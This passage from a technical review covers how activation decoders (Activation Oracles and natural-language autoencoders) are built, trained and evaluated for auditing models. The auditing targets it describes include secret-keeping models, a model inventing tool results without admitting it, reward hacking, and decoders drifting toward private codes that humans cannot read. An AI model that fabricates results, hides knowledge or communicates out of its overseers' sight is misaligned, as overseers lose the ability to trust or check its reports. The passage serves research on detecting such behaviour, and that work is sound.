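One way to include other positions without a longer prompt is to combine them into a single vector. Bazzani and Mossing added a small attention layer that does this for all positions before t. Let H be a matrix whose rows are the earlier layer-24 activations, and let W_K and W_V be learned matrices:

K = H · W_Kᵀ

V = H · W_Vᵀ

q̂ = h₂₄(t) / ‖h₂₄(t)‖

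z(t) = softmax(τ · q̂ · K̂ᵀ) · V

Each row of K is a key for one earlier position, and K̂ is the same matrix with every row rescaled to length 1, so multiplying q̂ by K̂ᵀ gives the cosine between the current activation and each key. The softmax turns these cosines into weights that add up to 1, and z(t) is the weighted average of the rows of V. The decoder receives z(t) in a 29th slot, after the 28 layers.

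The learned number τ controls how strongly the weights are concentrated on the best match. Suppose one of 300 earlier positions has a cosine of 0.8 and the other 299 have a cosine of 0. With τ = 1, the matching position receives 0.7% of the weight, and z(t) is close to a plain average. With τ = 10, the matching position receives 91%.

Attention pooling improved results on only one test, in which a judge infers from the descriptions when a prose excerpt was written. This makes sense if evidence of a period's style is spread over many words. On the other tests, the pooled version did about as well as the multilayer NLA. The target was still the activation at position t, so training again didn't directly reward the decoder for reporting information from other positions. A single vector also can't hold much detail about hundreds of tokens.

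### Averaging over a window

Bazzani and Mossing also tested a simpler method, mean pooling, which is intended to reduce the cost of reading long transcripts. It averages the activations in a window of w tokens after rescaling each to length 1:

h̄(t) = (1/w) · Σ h(t − i) / ‖h(t − i)‖, for i from 0 to w − 1

Averaging activations over windows of 64 tokens reduces the number of descriptions needed for a 10,000-token transcript from 10,000 to 157. However, averaging can hide what the user is looking for, depending on how many positions contain it.

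A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a concept adds the same vector to k of the w activations, and each activation also contains unrelated content that varies randomly from position to position. Averaging reduces the concept to k/w of its original strength and the unrelated content to 1/√w. Compared with a single activation that contains the concept, the ratio of concept to unrelated content changes by a factor of

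(k/w) / (1/√w) = k/√w

The table gives this factor for a concept present at one position and for one present throughout a 16-token passage, assuming the window covers as much of the passage as it can.

| Window size w | Concept at one position | Concept throughout 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 4 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 256 | 0.06 | 1 |

Real activations from neighbouring positions share a topic and style, which do not average out, so the benefit for a long passage would be smaller than this.

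In the secret-word models, descriptions mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than elsewhere, and recovery of the word fell steadily as the window grew. Pooling might reduce recovery less in other models. Across twelve models built on four base models, Torrielli and colleagues found the secret word in the descriptions of 14% to 27% of positions.

For the opposite case, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a required tool was broken. They kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Descriptions from anywhere in the invented passage were about equally likely to indicate a fabrication, so detection rose with window size until the window extended beyond the passage, and then fell.

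Results on this test varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use it to rank versions of the NLA. They also centred each window on the invented value. An investigator who doesn't know where the invented value is would have to use regularly spaced windows, some of which would cover only part of it.

An NLA trained on single activations has never received an average, so some of the loss at large windows could come from unfamiliar input. Bazzani and Mossing therefore trained a multiscale NLA, which receives averages from layers 8 to 35 and has to reconstruct the average at layer 24. Three-quarters of its training examples used a window of 1, and the rest were split equally among windows of 4, 16, 64 and 256. At large windows, it recovered secret words and added concepts better than the multilayer NLA, so training on averages recovers some of the loss. At a window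 of 1, the two performed similarly on most tests, although the multiscale NLA did better on secret words, which Bazzani and Mossing could not explain.

### Why a higher score can mislead

The clearest gain from adding positions comes from a test of backtracking, in which a reasoning model abandons one line of thought for another. Bauer and colleagues asked the original Activation Oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack and graded the answers for correctness out of 5. The average score rose from 1.26 with only the final activation to 2.10 with the last 50. Qwen3-8B itself, given the full text and the same question, did about as well as the oracle with 20 activations and worse than the oracle with 50. Hallucinations also decreased roughly linearly as the number of positions increased.

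They suggest that the relevant information is spread over many tokens. But 50 activations also make it easier to recover the text, which may state the reason for backtracking. Zhao and colleagues found that reconstruction from a single activation gets worse as the passage gets longer. With an activation from every token, the decoder needs to recover only about one token from each. The decoder could then answer from the recovered text, which is called text inversion. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* supports this explanation with an editing experiment on the backtracking task, which suggests that the oracle's correct answers mostly restate keywords near the position being read.

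The oracle outperformed Qwen3-8B given the full text, but that doesn't rule this out, because the oracle was specially trained and Qwen3-8B was only prompted. A fairer comparison would train a second model on the same questions, with the text in place of the activations. Bauer and colleagues tried this once, early in their project, and the second model performed about as well as the oracle, but they don't trust the run enough to treat it as strong evidence.

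NLAs have the same difficulty. Bazzani and Mossing trained a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive positions without pooling them. Like attention pooling, it improved the dating of prose and had no clear effect on the other tests by the end of training. But its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. Copied text can help rebuild an activation without telling the user anything new. A model given only the last 12 tokens of the source reached 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than guessing the average activation. The 12-position NLA reached about 0.8.

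Karvonen and colleagues tried to limit text inversion during training by using a single activation in two-thirds of their classification examples. Some of their tests are better evidence about the value of extra positions because the prompts don't contain the answer, so a decoder can't find it by recovering the text. In one, they fine-tuned models on invented facts about fictional people, such as a favourite food, and then gave the models only a person's name. In another, the model had learned the user's gender during fine-tuning, and the prompt only asked for it. Decoders did better with the full sequence than with a single activation on both tests. The secret-word prompts don't contain the answer either, but a single activation worked better on those. Extra positions can help a decoder find information that is absent from the text, but the backtracking result doesn't show how much of its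 gain came from such information.

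## Training data: token prediction, summaries and questions

To train a decoder, researchers need activations paired with texts that describe them, but nobody knows what the correct descriptions are. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) identifies the lack of such pairs as a key difficulty. Every dataset therefore uses a substitute available without reading the activation: the surrounding text, a summary of that text, or answers to questions about it.

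A substitute label can be true of the text without being encoded in the activation. In its introduction to Activation Oracles, Anthropic gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. A decoder trained to state users' nationalities might learn to make that inference itself, because training would reward it for the correct label.

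### Predicting the surrounding text

The easiest training targets to obtain come from the surrounding text. Researchers record an activation at some token and train the decoder to write the tokens that came before or after it. Suppose the activation comes from the last word of "Thousands of protesters have marched through London". If each word is one token and the decoder is asked for the previous three tokens, the correct answer is "have marched through". Nobody has to write labels, so the dataset can be as large as the supply of text.

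Predicting earlier tokens trains the decoder to recover the input, which text inversion also requires. Predicting later tokens should train it to read the target model's predictions of what comes next. Bauer and colleagues object that predicting later tokens in ordinary web text mostly requires the earlier text. The target model had no influence on how a web page continues, so a decoder can do well by recovering the earlier text and continuing it by itself.

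Some researchers prefer on-policy data, meaning text that the target model wrote. The target sampled each token of this text from its own probabilities, so the best possible prediction of the next token comes from reading those probabilities accurately. The advantage shrinks for tokens further ahead, because they also depend on random choices made after the activation was computed.

Bauer and colleagues measured a small gain when they replaced web text with the target model's chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). The average score on their AObench tests rose from 0.244 to 0.274. They describe the original Activation Oracles as using only web text for this task, but Karvonen and colleagues report an equal mix of web text and chat logs. If the baseline used only web text, part of the gain may come from the change of genre rather than from using the target's own words.

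### Summaries written by another model

A decoder that only reproduces text gives its user little information beyond the text itself. NLAs start from summaries instead. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 write about each passage. They then fine-tuned the decoder to produce Opus's text from the activation. This step, called the warm start, comes before the NLA's main training because a decoder that has never received an activation produces nonsense.

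The prompt asks Opus to list the four or five features of the passage that would most help a language model predict what comes next, rather than to write an ordinary summary. It also asks Opus to end with the role of the final token. In one example, a passage on Korean history breaks off in the middle of a title, at "Annals of the Jos". Opus wrote that the name of the Joseon dynasty had to be completed, that the narrative was moving from a series of arrests in November 1519 to a cabinet meeting the next day, and that the style was that of a formal chronicle.

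Summaries like this teach the decoder to describe both the context and the likely continuation. They contain information about the activation, since after the warm start a second model can typically rebuild activations from the decoder's text with a score of 0.3 to 0.4, where 1 is perfect.

But Opus is given only the passage, so its summary is a guess about what another model would pay attention to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. They used mainly web-like text for the warm start because it contains no assistant whose thoughts Opus might speculate about, but they did not carefully study whether this helps.

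Opus's format of short paragraphs with topic headings persists through all the later training, and its choice of subjects may persist too. If Opus's summaries often include genre but rarely include a running total in a calculation, the decoder will start with the same bias. Researchers could test whether the bias lasts by warm-starting two decoders on summaries from differently worded prompts, giving both the same main training, and comparing their descriptions of the same activations.

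Summaries can also include details that the activation doesn't contain. For example, the activation at "Jos" may not contain the date of the arrests. If it doesn't, the decoder can only learn to supply a plausible date.

### Questions whose answers follow from a prompt

Pan and colleagues wanted a decoder that could answer open-ended questions about how a model will behave. Most prompts produce no behaviour worth asking about. For example, a model asked for the colour of the sky answers in its usual style. The researchers therefore put an instruction (the "control") before the user's message (the "stimulus"). If the control tells the model to imagine being a pirate, its reply (the "completion") might be "It be blue, matey". The answer to the question "How will the assistant speak?" is then "Like a pirate".

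OpenAI's o1-preview model wrote most of the dataset. Starting from a handwritten list, it generated thousands of controls, expanded each into a short dialogue, and wrote questions and answers about the dialogue. Of the 16,732 items, 4,670 give the model a goal, 3,359 give it a persona, and 8,703 supply information, such as a story, that the questions are about.

A decoder that received activations from the control could simply pick out the word "pirate", so Pan and colleagues often withhold those activations. The decoder must then rely on whatever information attention has carried from the control to later tokens. In the dialogue below, the control is a request for a brief sense of triumphant hubris, and the user is hesitant to set ambitious goals.

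| Activations given to the decoder | Question, in brief | Answer, in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How does the assistant craft its responses? | With a brief sense of self-assured victory |
| Stimulus | How will it talk about past difficulties? | With superiority, as if overcoming them were second nature |
| Stimulus and completion | What will it add to a discussion of realistic expectations? | That others may need them, but it does not |

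The decoder is a copy of the target model, which is Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the main experiments. Activations from the target model's layer 15 replace the decoder's own vectors at layer 0. Pan and colleagues chose these two layers by comparing 25 combinations. They then train a LoRA to raise the probability of the correct answer, given the activations and the question.

This training carries over to personas outside the dataset. In one test, a hidden instruction told the target model to act as one of 25 scientists, and the decoder received only activations from the user's message. GPT-4o then used the decoder's answers to pick the scientist from the list, and was right 92% of the time. The method was 18.7 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4 working from the whole dialogue. A persona can evidently be decoded from the activations of later tokens, at least when the model has been explicitly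 told to adopt it.

The labels describe the instruction, not the target's response to it. Pan and colleagues had o1-preview write the completions because it followed the instructions better than the target did. A training example can therefore teach the decoder that the assistant is boastful even when the target would have answered normally. The conference abstract of *LatentQA* accordingly calls the dataset "pseudo-labeled".

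### The Activation Oracles mixture

Karvonen and colleagues combined questions from LatentQA with yes/no classification and token prediction, for a total of one million examples.

| Task | Examples | Sample question | Sample answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token prediction | 600,000 | What are the previous 12 tokens? | The 12 tokens |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? (The text places Paris in Italy.) | No |
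| LatentQA questions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | Formal and professional |

The classification examples come from seven existing datasets on subjects such as sentiment, verb tense and whether one sentence contradicts another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 20 versions of each question so that the decoder would not depend on one wording. Where a dataset contained only correct labels, Karvonen and colleagues substituted a wrong label half the time to create questions with the answer "No". They also varied which token near the end of the text supplied the activation, because always using the same position made the decoder generalise poorly.

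Half of the token prediction examples ask for tokens before those that supplied the activations, and half ask for tokens after them, with no overlap. Karvonen and colleagues give the maximum number of tokens to predict as 20 in their main text and 50 in their appendix.

To test the mixture, they trained oracles on LatentQA questions alone, then added classification, and finally added token prediction. Across twelve combinations of model and test, the full mixture did best in ten and was within the margin of error of the best in the other two. On tests with secret-keeping models built on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B, oracles trained on LatentQA questions alone were already about as good as the best earlier interpretability methods. On Qwen3-8B, the LatentQA-only oracles did poorly, and the added data helped a great deal.

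The broader mixture also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. With LatentQA questions alone, accuracy at identifying a user's gender from a model that concealed it fell from 91% at the best learning rate to 65% at the next best. With the full mixture, results were fairly stable at all but the highest learning rate.

Adding datasets increases both the variety and the amount of training data. To separate the two effects, Karvonen and colleagues trained three oracles on Qwen3-8B. The first used 400,000 examples of LatentQA questions and classification. The second used the same number of examples, but 60% of them were token prediction, and it did better than the first on most tests. The third used the full million examples and did best overall. The researchers conclude that both variety and quantity help.

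The comparison matches the number of examples but not the number of answer tokens, which weakens the evidence that diversity helps. A yes/no answer is about one token long, while a token-prediction answer averages 10.5 tokens if the maximum is 20, or 25.5 if it is 50. The oracle with the mixed data therefore trained on several times as many answer tokens. Token prediction may also be a better task than classification, whatever else is in the mixture. Replacing it with another new task while keeping the number of answer tokens equal would show whether variety itself matters.

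Training on questions about sparse autoencoder features made the oracle better at describing those features but brought little or no improvement on the tests of hidden knowledge and behaviour, so Karvonen and colleagues left these questions out.

The best mixture also depends on what the decoder is for. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares an oracle trained on an existing data mixture with one trained on questions written for a model that reads conversations directly. The new questions raised the AUC from 0.808 to 0.950 for detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. They lowered the AUC on the other four tests (from 0.829 to 0.763 for sycophancy, for example), and the average fell from 0.849 to 0.817.

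### Preparing a decoder for questions

Good questions are scarce, so a decoder can first learn to read activations from more plentiful data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with Claude Opus 4.6. They took NLA decoders from four points in training and fine-tuned each on LatentQA questions. They also trained decoders on 16,000 to 3 million sequences to write the 1 to 50 tokens that preceded an activation, then fine-tuned them on the same questions.

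Every decoder that began as an NLA did better than one trained on questions alone. More NLA training did not steadily improve the answers, and the warm start on summaries sometimes gave better results than the reinforcement learning that followed it. Decoders prepared with token prediction were often competitive and took less computing power to train. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLA training is not currently the most practical way to prepare a question-answering decoder.

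Token prediction failed conspicuously on one test, CoT Hints, where the decoders trained on two and three million sequences ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text. The later fine-tuning was apparently too weak to override their token-prediction training. Karvonen and colleagues mix all three tasks from the start, which may avoid the problem because the decoder has to use the question to identify the task.

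Small differences in this comparison mean little, because rewording a question could shift a score by ten points in either direction. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked why an assistant had answered as it did, and whether it had done so out of ethical concern. The second wording suggests an answer, so a decoder can agree without using the activation. The researchers suspect that relying on a single narrow set of questions made this sensitivity worse.

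### Questions about text the target has not yet written

Bauer and colleagues found the LatentQA dataset to be low quality. They argue that its answers are often hard to retrieve from the activations, which encourages the decoder to reconstruct the text or guess. They also object that the questions concern details of a prompt rather than the target's own reasoning, and that o1 is now outdated.

The persona test suggests that the first of these objections is too broad, since later tokens carry some instructions clearly. The objection is more convincing for the items that supply information, which make up just over half of LatentQA. A model generally doesn't need to keep every detail of a story it has just read available while it processes the user's next message.

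The replacement starts from a chain of thought that the target model wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits it in two and writes a question about the second part, while the decoder receives activations only from the first. Sonnet is instructed to write a question that is hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. For instance, if the first part ends just after the model has solved an equation and the second begins with the model substituting the solution back in, a suitable question would be what the model is about to do with its result.

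Bauer and colleagues call their two aims solvability and targetedness. A question is solvable if the activations contain the answer, and targeted if recovering the text is not enough to answer it. The two aims conflict because a more predictable continuation is more likely to be encoded in the activations, but is also easier for a good language model to guess from the text.

With everything else in the recipe unchanged, the new questions raised the AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310, averaged over three training runs. This gain is about twice that from on-policy token prediction and the largest that Bauer and colleagues found from any single change. LatentQA supplies only 6.4% of the examples in the original recipe, so a small share of the data can evidently have a large effect on the decoder's answers.

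It is less clear which property of the new questions helped, because the swap changed their design, the source text and the model that wrote the questions. The new questions are also about a model's reasoning, as are some AObench tests, so the training data now resembles the tests more closely. A useful control would have Sonnet 4.6 write questions about the first part of the same chains of thought. If the new questions still did better than these, the improvement would have to come from asking about the continuation.

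The new questions made the oracle's answers more specific. At first this produced more recognisable hallucinations, which Bauer and colleagues attribute to specific claims being easier to identify as false. The hallucination score (higher is better) then rose from 68.8% to 84.6% with the rest of their changes. The score for avoiding vagueness rose from 0.076 to 0.205 over the whole recipe, and most of that gain came from the new questions and the use of several layers.

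Nobody has directly checked that the questions can be answered from the activations. Sonnet receives the text but not the activations, so it can only guess what they contain. In some cases the activations may not contain an answer, because the target's next step was not yet determined when the first part ended.

### How unanswerable questions teach guessing and vagueness

Suppose a question has four possible answers and the activation leaves all four equally likely. The decoder gets the lowest expected loss on the deciding token by giving each answer a probability of 25%:

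−ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39

If it instead gave 20% to each answer and 20% to "the activation does not show this", the loss would be higher:

−ln 0.20 ≈ 1.61

No reference answer is "I don't know," so training makes the decoder less likely to give that response. Training instead teaches it to name one of the four options even when it can't determine the answer, in the same tone it would use if it could, and those guesses are wrong three times out of four.

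Vague reference answers can also teach a decoder to answer vaguely. Suppose that 30% of the reference answers to a question describe the assistant as thoughtful, and the other 70% are split equally among ten specific goals. If the activation gives no further clue, a well-trained decoder assigns a probability of 30% to "thoughtful" and 7% to each goal. Pan and colleagues generate answers by always taking the most likely next token, so their decoder would answer "thoughtful" every time, which is often true but gives the user almost no information.

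LatentQA contains answers of this kind, or at least its prompt encourages them. The prompt gives o1-preview sample answers to imitate. For a control that tells the assistant to make the user reflect on mortality, one sample answer is that it "subtly encourages the user to explore meaningful topics without being direct". This answer doesn't mention mortality and would fit many other instructions.

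A decoder can also use material from a question to make up a false answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked why an assistant had responded as it did to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one decoder invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers find such inventions harder to recognise than those in an NLA's unprompted descriptions. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* makes the related criticism that training on questions combines reading the activation with answering, so it is difficult to tell information in the activation from the decoder's prior knowledge.

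*Current activation oracles are hard to use* recommends training oracles to admit uncertainty. The difficulty is knowing which training questions deserve "the activation does not show this" as their answer. One way to estimate this would be to borrow the mismatch test that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use to set the injection scale and apply it to each held-out question:

benefit = loss with an unrelated activation − loss with the correct activation

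If the activation provides almost no benefit, researchers could remove the question or change its answer to "I don't know". This test requires a well-trained decoder, since a poor one may miss information that is in the activation. Bauer and colleagues instead propose writing questions only about topics that recur when an NLA describes the same activation many times.

### Why a lower loss need not bring better answers

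A decoder can lower its loss just by learning how the reference answers are usually phrased, as the adapters' bias vectors showed. Take a 25-token answer in which a single token names the assistant's goal. If learning the usual phrasing slightly better lowers the loss on each of the other 24 tokens by 0.05, the total falls by 1.2. The total would fall by the same amount if the probability of the correct goal rose from 10% to 33%, so the loss curve alone doesn't show whether the decoder has become better at identifying the goal.

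Testing on held-out questions does not remove this problem if the same process produced both those questions and the training data. Pan and colleagues found that the loss on new LatentQA items fell as they increased the training data from a quarter of the dataset to all of it. But those items share the style of the training data, so some of the improvement may come from better imitation of o1-preview's prose. Their persona test gives better evidence because it measures the accuracy of the answers. With models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters serving as both target and decoder, accuracy on the list of scientists was 12%, 88% and 92%, respectively.

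Training can also improve one kind of answer while worsening another. When Karvonen and colleagues varied the learning rate for Claude Haiku 3.5, yes/no and open-ended performance sometimes moved in opposite directions. Bauer and colleagues trained oracles further on narrow tasks about chains of thought, but these oracles never did better than simple linear probes. For a fixed yes/no question with enough labelled examples, a probe is therefore likely to be as accurate as a specially trained decoder, and it takes much less compute to run.

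## Training on reconstruction, preferences and behaviour

A decoder trained on reference text receives the correct preceding tokens at every step, so its loss never scores a description it wrote itself. In use, it continues from its own tokens, and one wrong name can lead to further details that fit that name.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* points out that this loss also gives every token equal weight. In one of its example texts, Carl Reiner hosted the Directors Guild of America Awards in 2002. If a decoder gives "Reiner" and an unimportant preposition the same low probability, both mistakes add the same amount to the loss, although only the first would mislead a reader.

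Training a decoder to imitate reference summaries can discourage true statements. Suppose an activation encodes a suspicion that a request is a test, but the reference summary omits it. If the decoder gives some probability to mentioning the suspicion, it gives less to the reference wording, and its loss rises.

Researchers have tried three other standards: whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the decoder's text, whether the decoder's text supports correct answers about the source text, and whether the decoder can predict what the target model does.

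### Rebuilding the activation

NLAs apply the first standard. The decoder writes a description y of an activation h, and a second model, the reconstructor R, tries to recover h from y alone. Training minimises the average squared error over many activations and sampled descriptions:

L = average of ‖h − R(y)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first rescale every activation to length 1. Their reconstructor is a copy of the target model that stops at the layer the activation came from. It receives a short prompt that presents the description as a text to be summarised. A learned affine map then turns the reconstructor's state at the last token into the estimate R(y).

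They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If the variance in the denominator is 0.5 and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Dividing by the variance matters because a model's activations are similar to one another. For vectors of length 1, the variance is 1 − ‖h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. If the variance is 0.5, h̄ has a length of about 0.71, which is also its mean cosine similarity with the individual activations. A reconstructor could reach that similarity without reading the description, by always outputting h̄, and its FVE would be 0.

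### One training step

The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, but the error signal can't pass back through the description into the decoder, because the description consists of discrete tokens that the decoder sampled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train the decoder by reinforcement learning. Each step has three parts:

1. The software draws a batch of activations, and the decoder writes a group of different descriptions for each one.
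2. The reconstructor estimates the activation from each description and takes one regression step to reduce its squared error.
3. Each description earns the reward r = −‖h − R(y)‖², and the decoder takes one reinforcement learning step to make high-reward descriptions more likely.

Both updates use the same batch and run in parallel. The reward treats the reconstructor as fixed within a step, although the reconstructor changes between steps.

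For open models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares each description with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four descriptions of one activation lead to errors of 0.20, 0.16, 0.14 and 0.10. The mean reward is −0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.036, so the advantages are −1.39, −0.28, 0.28 and 1.39. The update makes the last two descriptions more likely and the first two less likely. Comparing descriptions of the same activation corrects for some activations being harder to describe than others.

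Every token in a description shares the same advantage. If a description contains three useful sentences and one invented one, and it scores higher than the rest of its group, the update reinforces the invented sentence too. Separating useful sentences from invented ones requires comparing many descriptions, which takes a lot of sampling. Bazzani and Mossing use 256 activations per step, eight descriptions of each and 500 steps, or about a million descriptions for one small NLA.

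Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the negative logarithm of the error as the reward, so halving a large error raises the reward as much as halving a small one. They introduced the logarithm for Gemma-3-27B because a few of its activations had extremely large norms and produced huge errors. Rescaling the activations has since removed that problem. In informal experiments without the logarithm, training was slower and scores on chain-of-thought tests were slightly lower, but the writing was substantially better at the same FVE.

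### Keeping the descriptions in readable English

The reconstruction loss doesn't require y to be English, so the decoder and the reconstructor could in principle converge on strings of tokens that only they can use. In early experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues without a warm start on written summaries, some runs did begin producing garbled text while the FVE went up.

The warm start gives both models a shared starting point in ordinary prose. A penalty then keeps the decoder close to it:

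objective = r − β · KL

KL = average of log [p(y | h) / p₀(y | h)]

Here p is the probability that the current decoder gives to its own description, p₀ is the probability that the warm-started decoder gives to the same description, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the current decoder gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the warm-started decoder gives it 0.05, that token adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the total. A description written in a private code would add similar amounts at nearly every token. The penalty does little to prevent false statements, because the warm-started decoder can give an invented name as high a probability as the right one.

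It also only slows the drift. In the NLAs for Claude models, writing quality fell steadily over training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find this unsurprising because the training doesn't reward good writing.

Chalnev independently developed much the same method in Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles, with a decoder and a reconstructor, a supervised warm start, reinforcement learning on reconstruction and a KL penalty. The name comes from an idea in machine translation, that a sentence translated into another language and back should roughly match the original. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, called Consistency Lens.

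### What the extra training achieves, and its cost

The warm start typically brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. The FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling adds about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raised it from 0.38 to 0.71, cutting the unexplained variance by slightly more than half, in a day and a half on 16 H100s (576 GPU-hours).

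They also tested whether the descriptions became more useful, using five tasks in which a grader infers known facts from them. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions became more informative, but the rate of false claims about the source text stayed roughly flat.

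FVE is also a poor way to compare NLAs for different models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the two Haiku ones throughout training, yet it did best on four of the five tasks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that differences between the models themselves could explain this.

### Abilities that stop improving or get worse

Bazzani and Mossing tracked individual abilities during training, averaging over four NLA recipes for Qwen3-8B with three runs of each. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100 steps, but the scores diverged over the remaining 400.

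Recovery of secret words and detection of injected concepts kept improving for most of training. Results on two other tests stayed flat. The first test is to identify the age group of a blog's author. In the second, the target model sees 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks the right option, then one in which it marks a wrong option. If the model gets the last question wrong, a judge has to tell from the NLA's description whether the square caused the mistake.

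Performance declined on two tests even as the reconstruction reward kept rising. In one, the target model answers a mathematics problem immediately, and the description should mention a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. The other involves estimating when prose excerpts were written.

Bazzani and Mossing suggest a different explanation for each pattern. Where scores stayed flat, the activation may lack the information. Determining whether the square caused a mistake requires knowing what the model would have done without it, and an activation may contain little about that. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, also has more trouble inferring a blogger's age from the text than inferring a historical period or an author's native language.

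Where scores declined, the information was evidently still available, since earlier versions of the same NLA reported it, but it may not help the reconstructor enough. The NLA's descriptions can't exceed 150 tokens, so including one detail can mean leaving out another. If a remark about nineteenth-century style reduces the error less than a copied phrase of the same length, training will tend to replace the remark with the phrase. For secret words and injected concepts, the steady gains suggest that training rewards including the information and that the decoder is still learning to report it.

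Progress on a single concept can also be erratic. In the model trained to exploit reward-model biases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that mentions of those biases generally rose during training but spiked about halfway through for reasons they can't explain.

Someone who needs an NLA for a particular purpose should therefore save several checkpoints during training and choose between them with a test of that purpose. The checkpoint with the highest FVE may lack an ability that an earlier one had.

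### Rewarding true claims

Since the false-claim rate doesn't fall by itself, a natural remedy is to add accuracy to the reward. Bazzani and Mossing did this for the last 50 steps of training. Claude Opus 4.8 received the source text, four continuations of it and the group of descriptions, and gave each description an accuracy score s from 1 to 9. The total reward became

r + 0.0213 · (s − 5) / 4

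They chose the constant so that the accuracy term would account for about half of the variation in the reward. Claims about the source text became substantially more accurate, and the only meaningful loss was in sensitivity to injected concepts.

That loss matters because an injected concept is present in the activation but absent from the text. Training with a judge that checks descriptions against the text may lead the decoder to omit such content, which is often what an auditor is looking for. The judge's instructions also give no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, because the judge cannot check them. The reward can therefore make an NLA more accurate about the input without making it more accurate about the model's reasoning.

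Bazzani and Mossing first tried penalising false claims throughout training. This made false claims less common, but mainly by making the descriptions vague and hedged. For a text about a Korean language event with prizes from Cornell, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the one trained for accuracy throughout produced the phrase "likely university setting".

Suppose a correct specific claim earns one point, a false one loses one point and a vague one earns nothing. If the decoder can name the right university 30% of the time, naming one has an expected value of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so it scores better by writing "a university". This is the right behaviour if the activation doesn't encode the name, but if the decoder could have learned to read the name with more training, it misses that chance because it gets no more practice once it stops naming universities. After only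 50 steps of accuracy training, a judge's vagueness rating rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.6.

The forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* (2026) describes a version that needs no judge and so takes less compute. The reward for its NLA, which is for Qwen 3.6-27B, includes the share of names, numbers and similar specifics in a description that also appear in the source text. If a description mentions Jake and 17 and the text contains only Jake, the share is 0.5.

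| Further training steps | Share of specifics found in the text | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.413 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

Accuracy more than tripled and reconstruction did not get worse, so the false names were not needed to reach that FVE. Language-model judges chose the new descriptions over the old ones 83.6% of the time. They had chosen the output of the original reinforcement learning over the warm start's only 54.5% of the time, which is close to chance.

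The result comes from one model, and exact matching is an imperfect measure. It counts "seventeen" as false if the text has "17", it rewards copying, and a decoder can raise its share of matches by naming only one detail that is likely to be right. The judges' preference makes it unlikely that the descriptions had become empty, but a count of correct specifics per description would show whether they had.

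### Preference training on recovered text

AVPO, the method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, scores the decoder's text by whether it supports correct answers. First, a decoder with UAV's Q-Former adapter receives the activation of the last token in a text of at most 64 tokens and tries to write out the text. A separate frozen model then answers questions from the recovered text alone, so a user can read that text and check whether it supports an answer.

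Training starts with ordinary imitation of the source texts. The decoder then writes eight versions of each text, and each version earns a reward made up of three scores:

R = 0.35 · gist + 0.35 · detail + 0.30 · anchor

For the gist and detail scores, Qwen3-32B answers one general and one specific question from the recovered text, then judges its answers against the original. The anchor score compares the sets of proper nouns and numbers in the two texts. If the original contains Alice, Paris and 2024 and the recovered text contains Alice and London, one anchor matches and the score is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. With a gist score of 0.75 and a detail score of 0.25, the total reward would be 0.35 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47.

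The best version becomes the preferred text y⁺ and the worst becomes the rejected text y⁻, provided that their rewards differ by more than 0.2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then minimises

loss = −log σ(β · [log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)])

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, p₀ is the decoder before this round, and β is 0.1. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred text by 2 and lowers that of the rejected text by 3, the loss falls to about 0.47. After each round, the new decoder writes the versions used in the next round.

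The overall score in the table is the average of the gist and detail scores on test texts. A text counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-token sequences are repeats.

| Target and decoder | Score before DPO | Score after one round | Score after the selected round | Repetitive texts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
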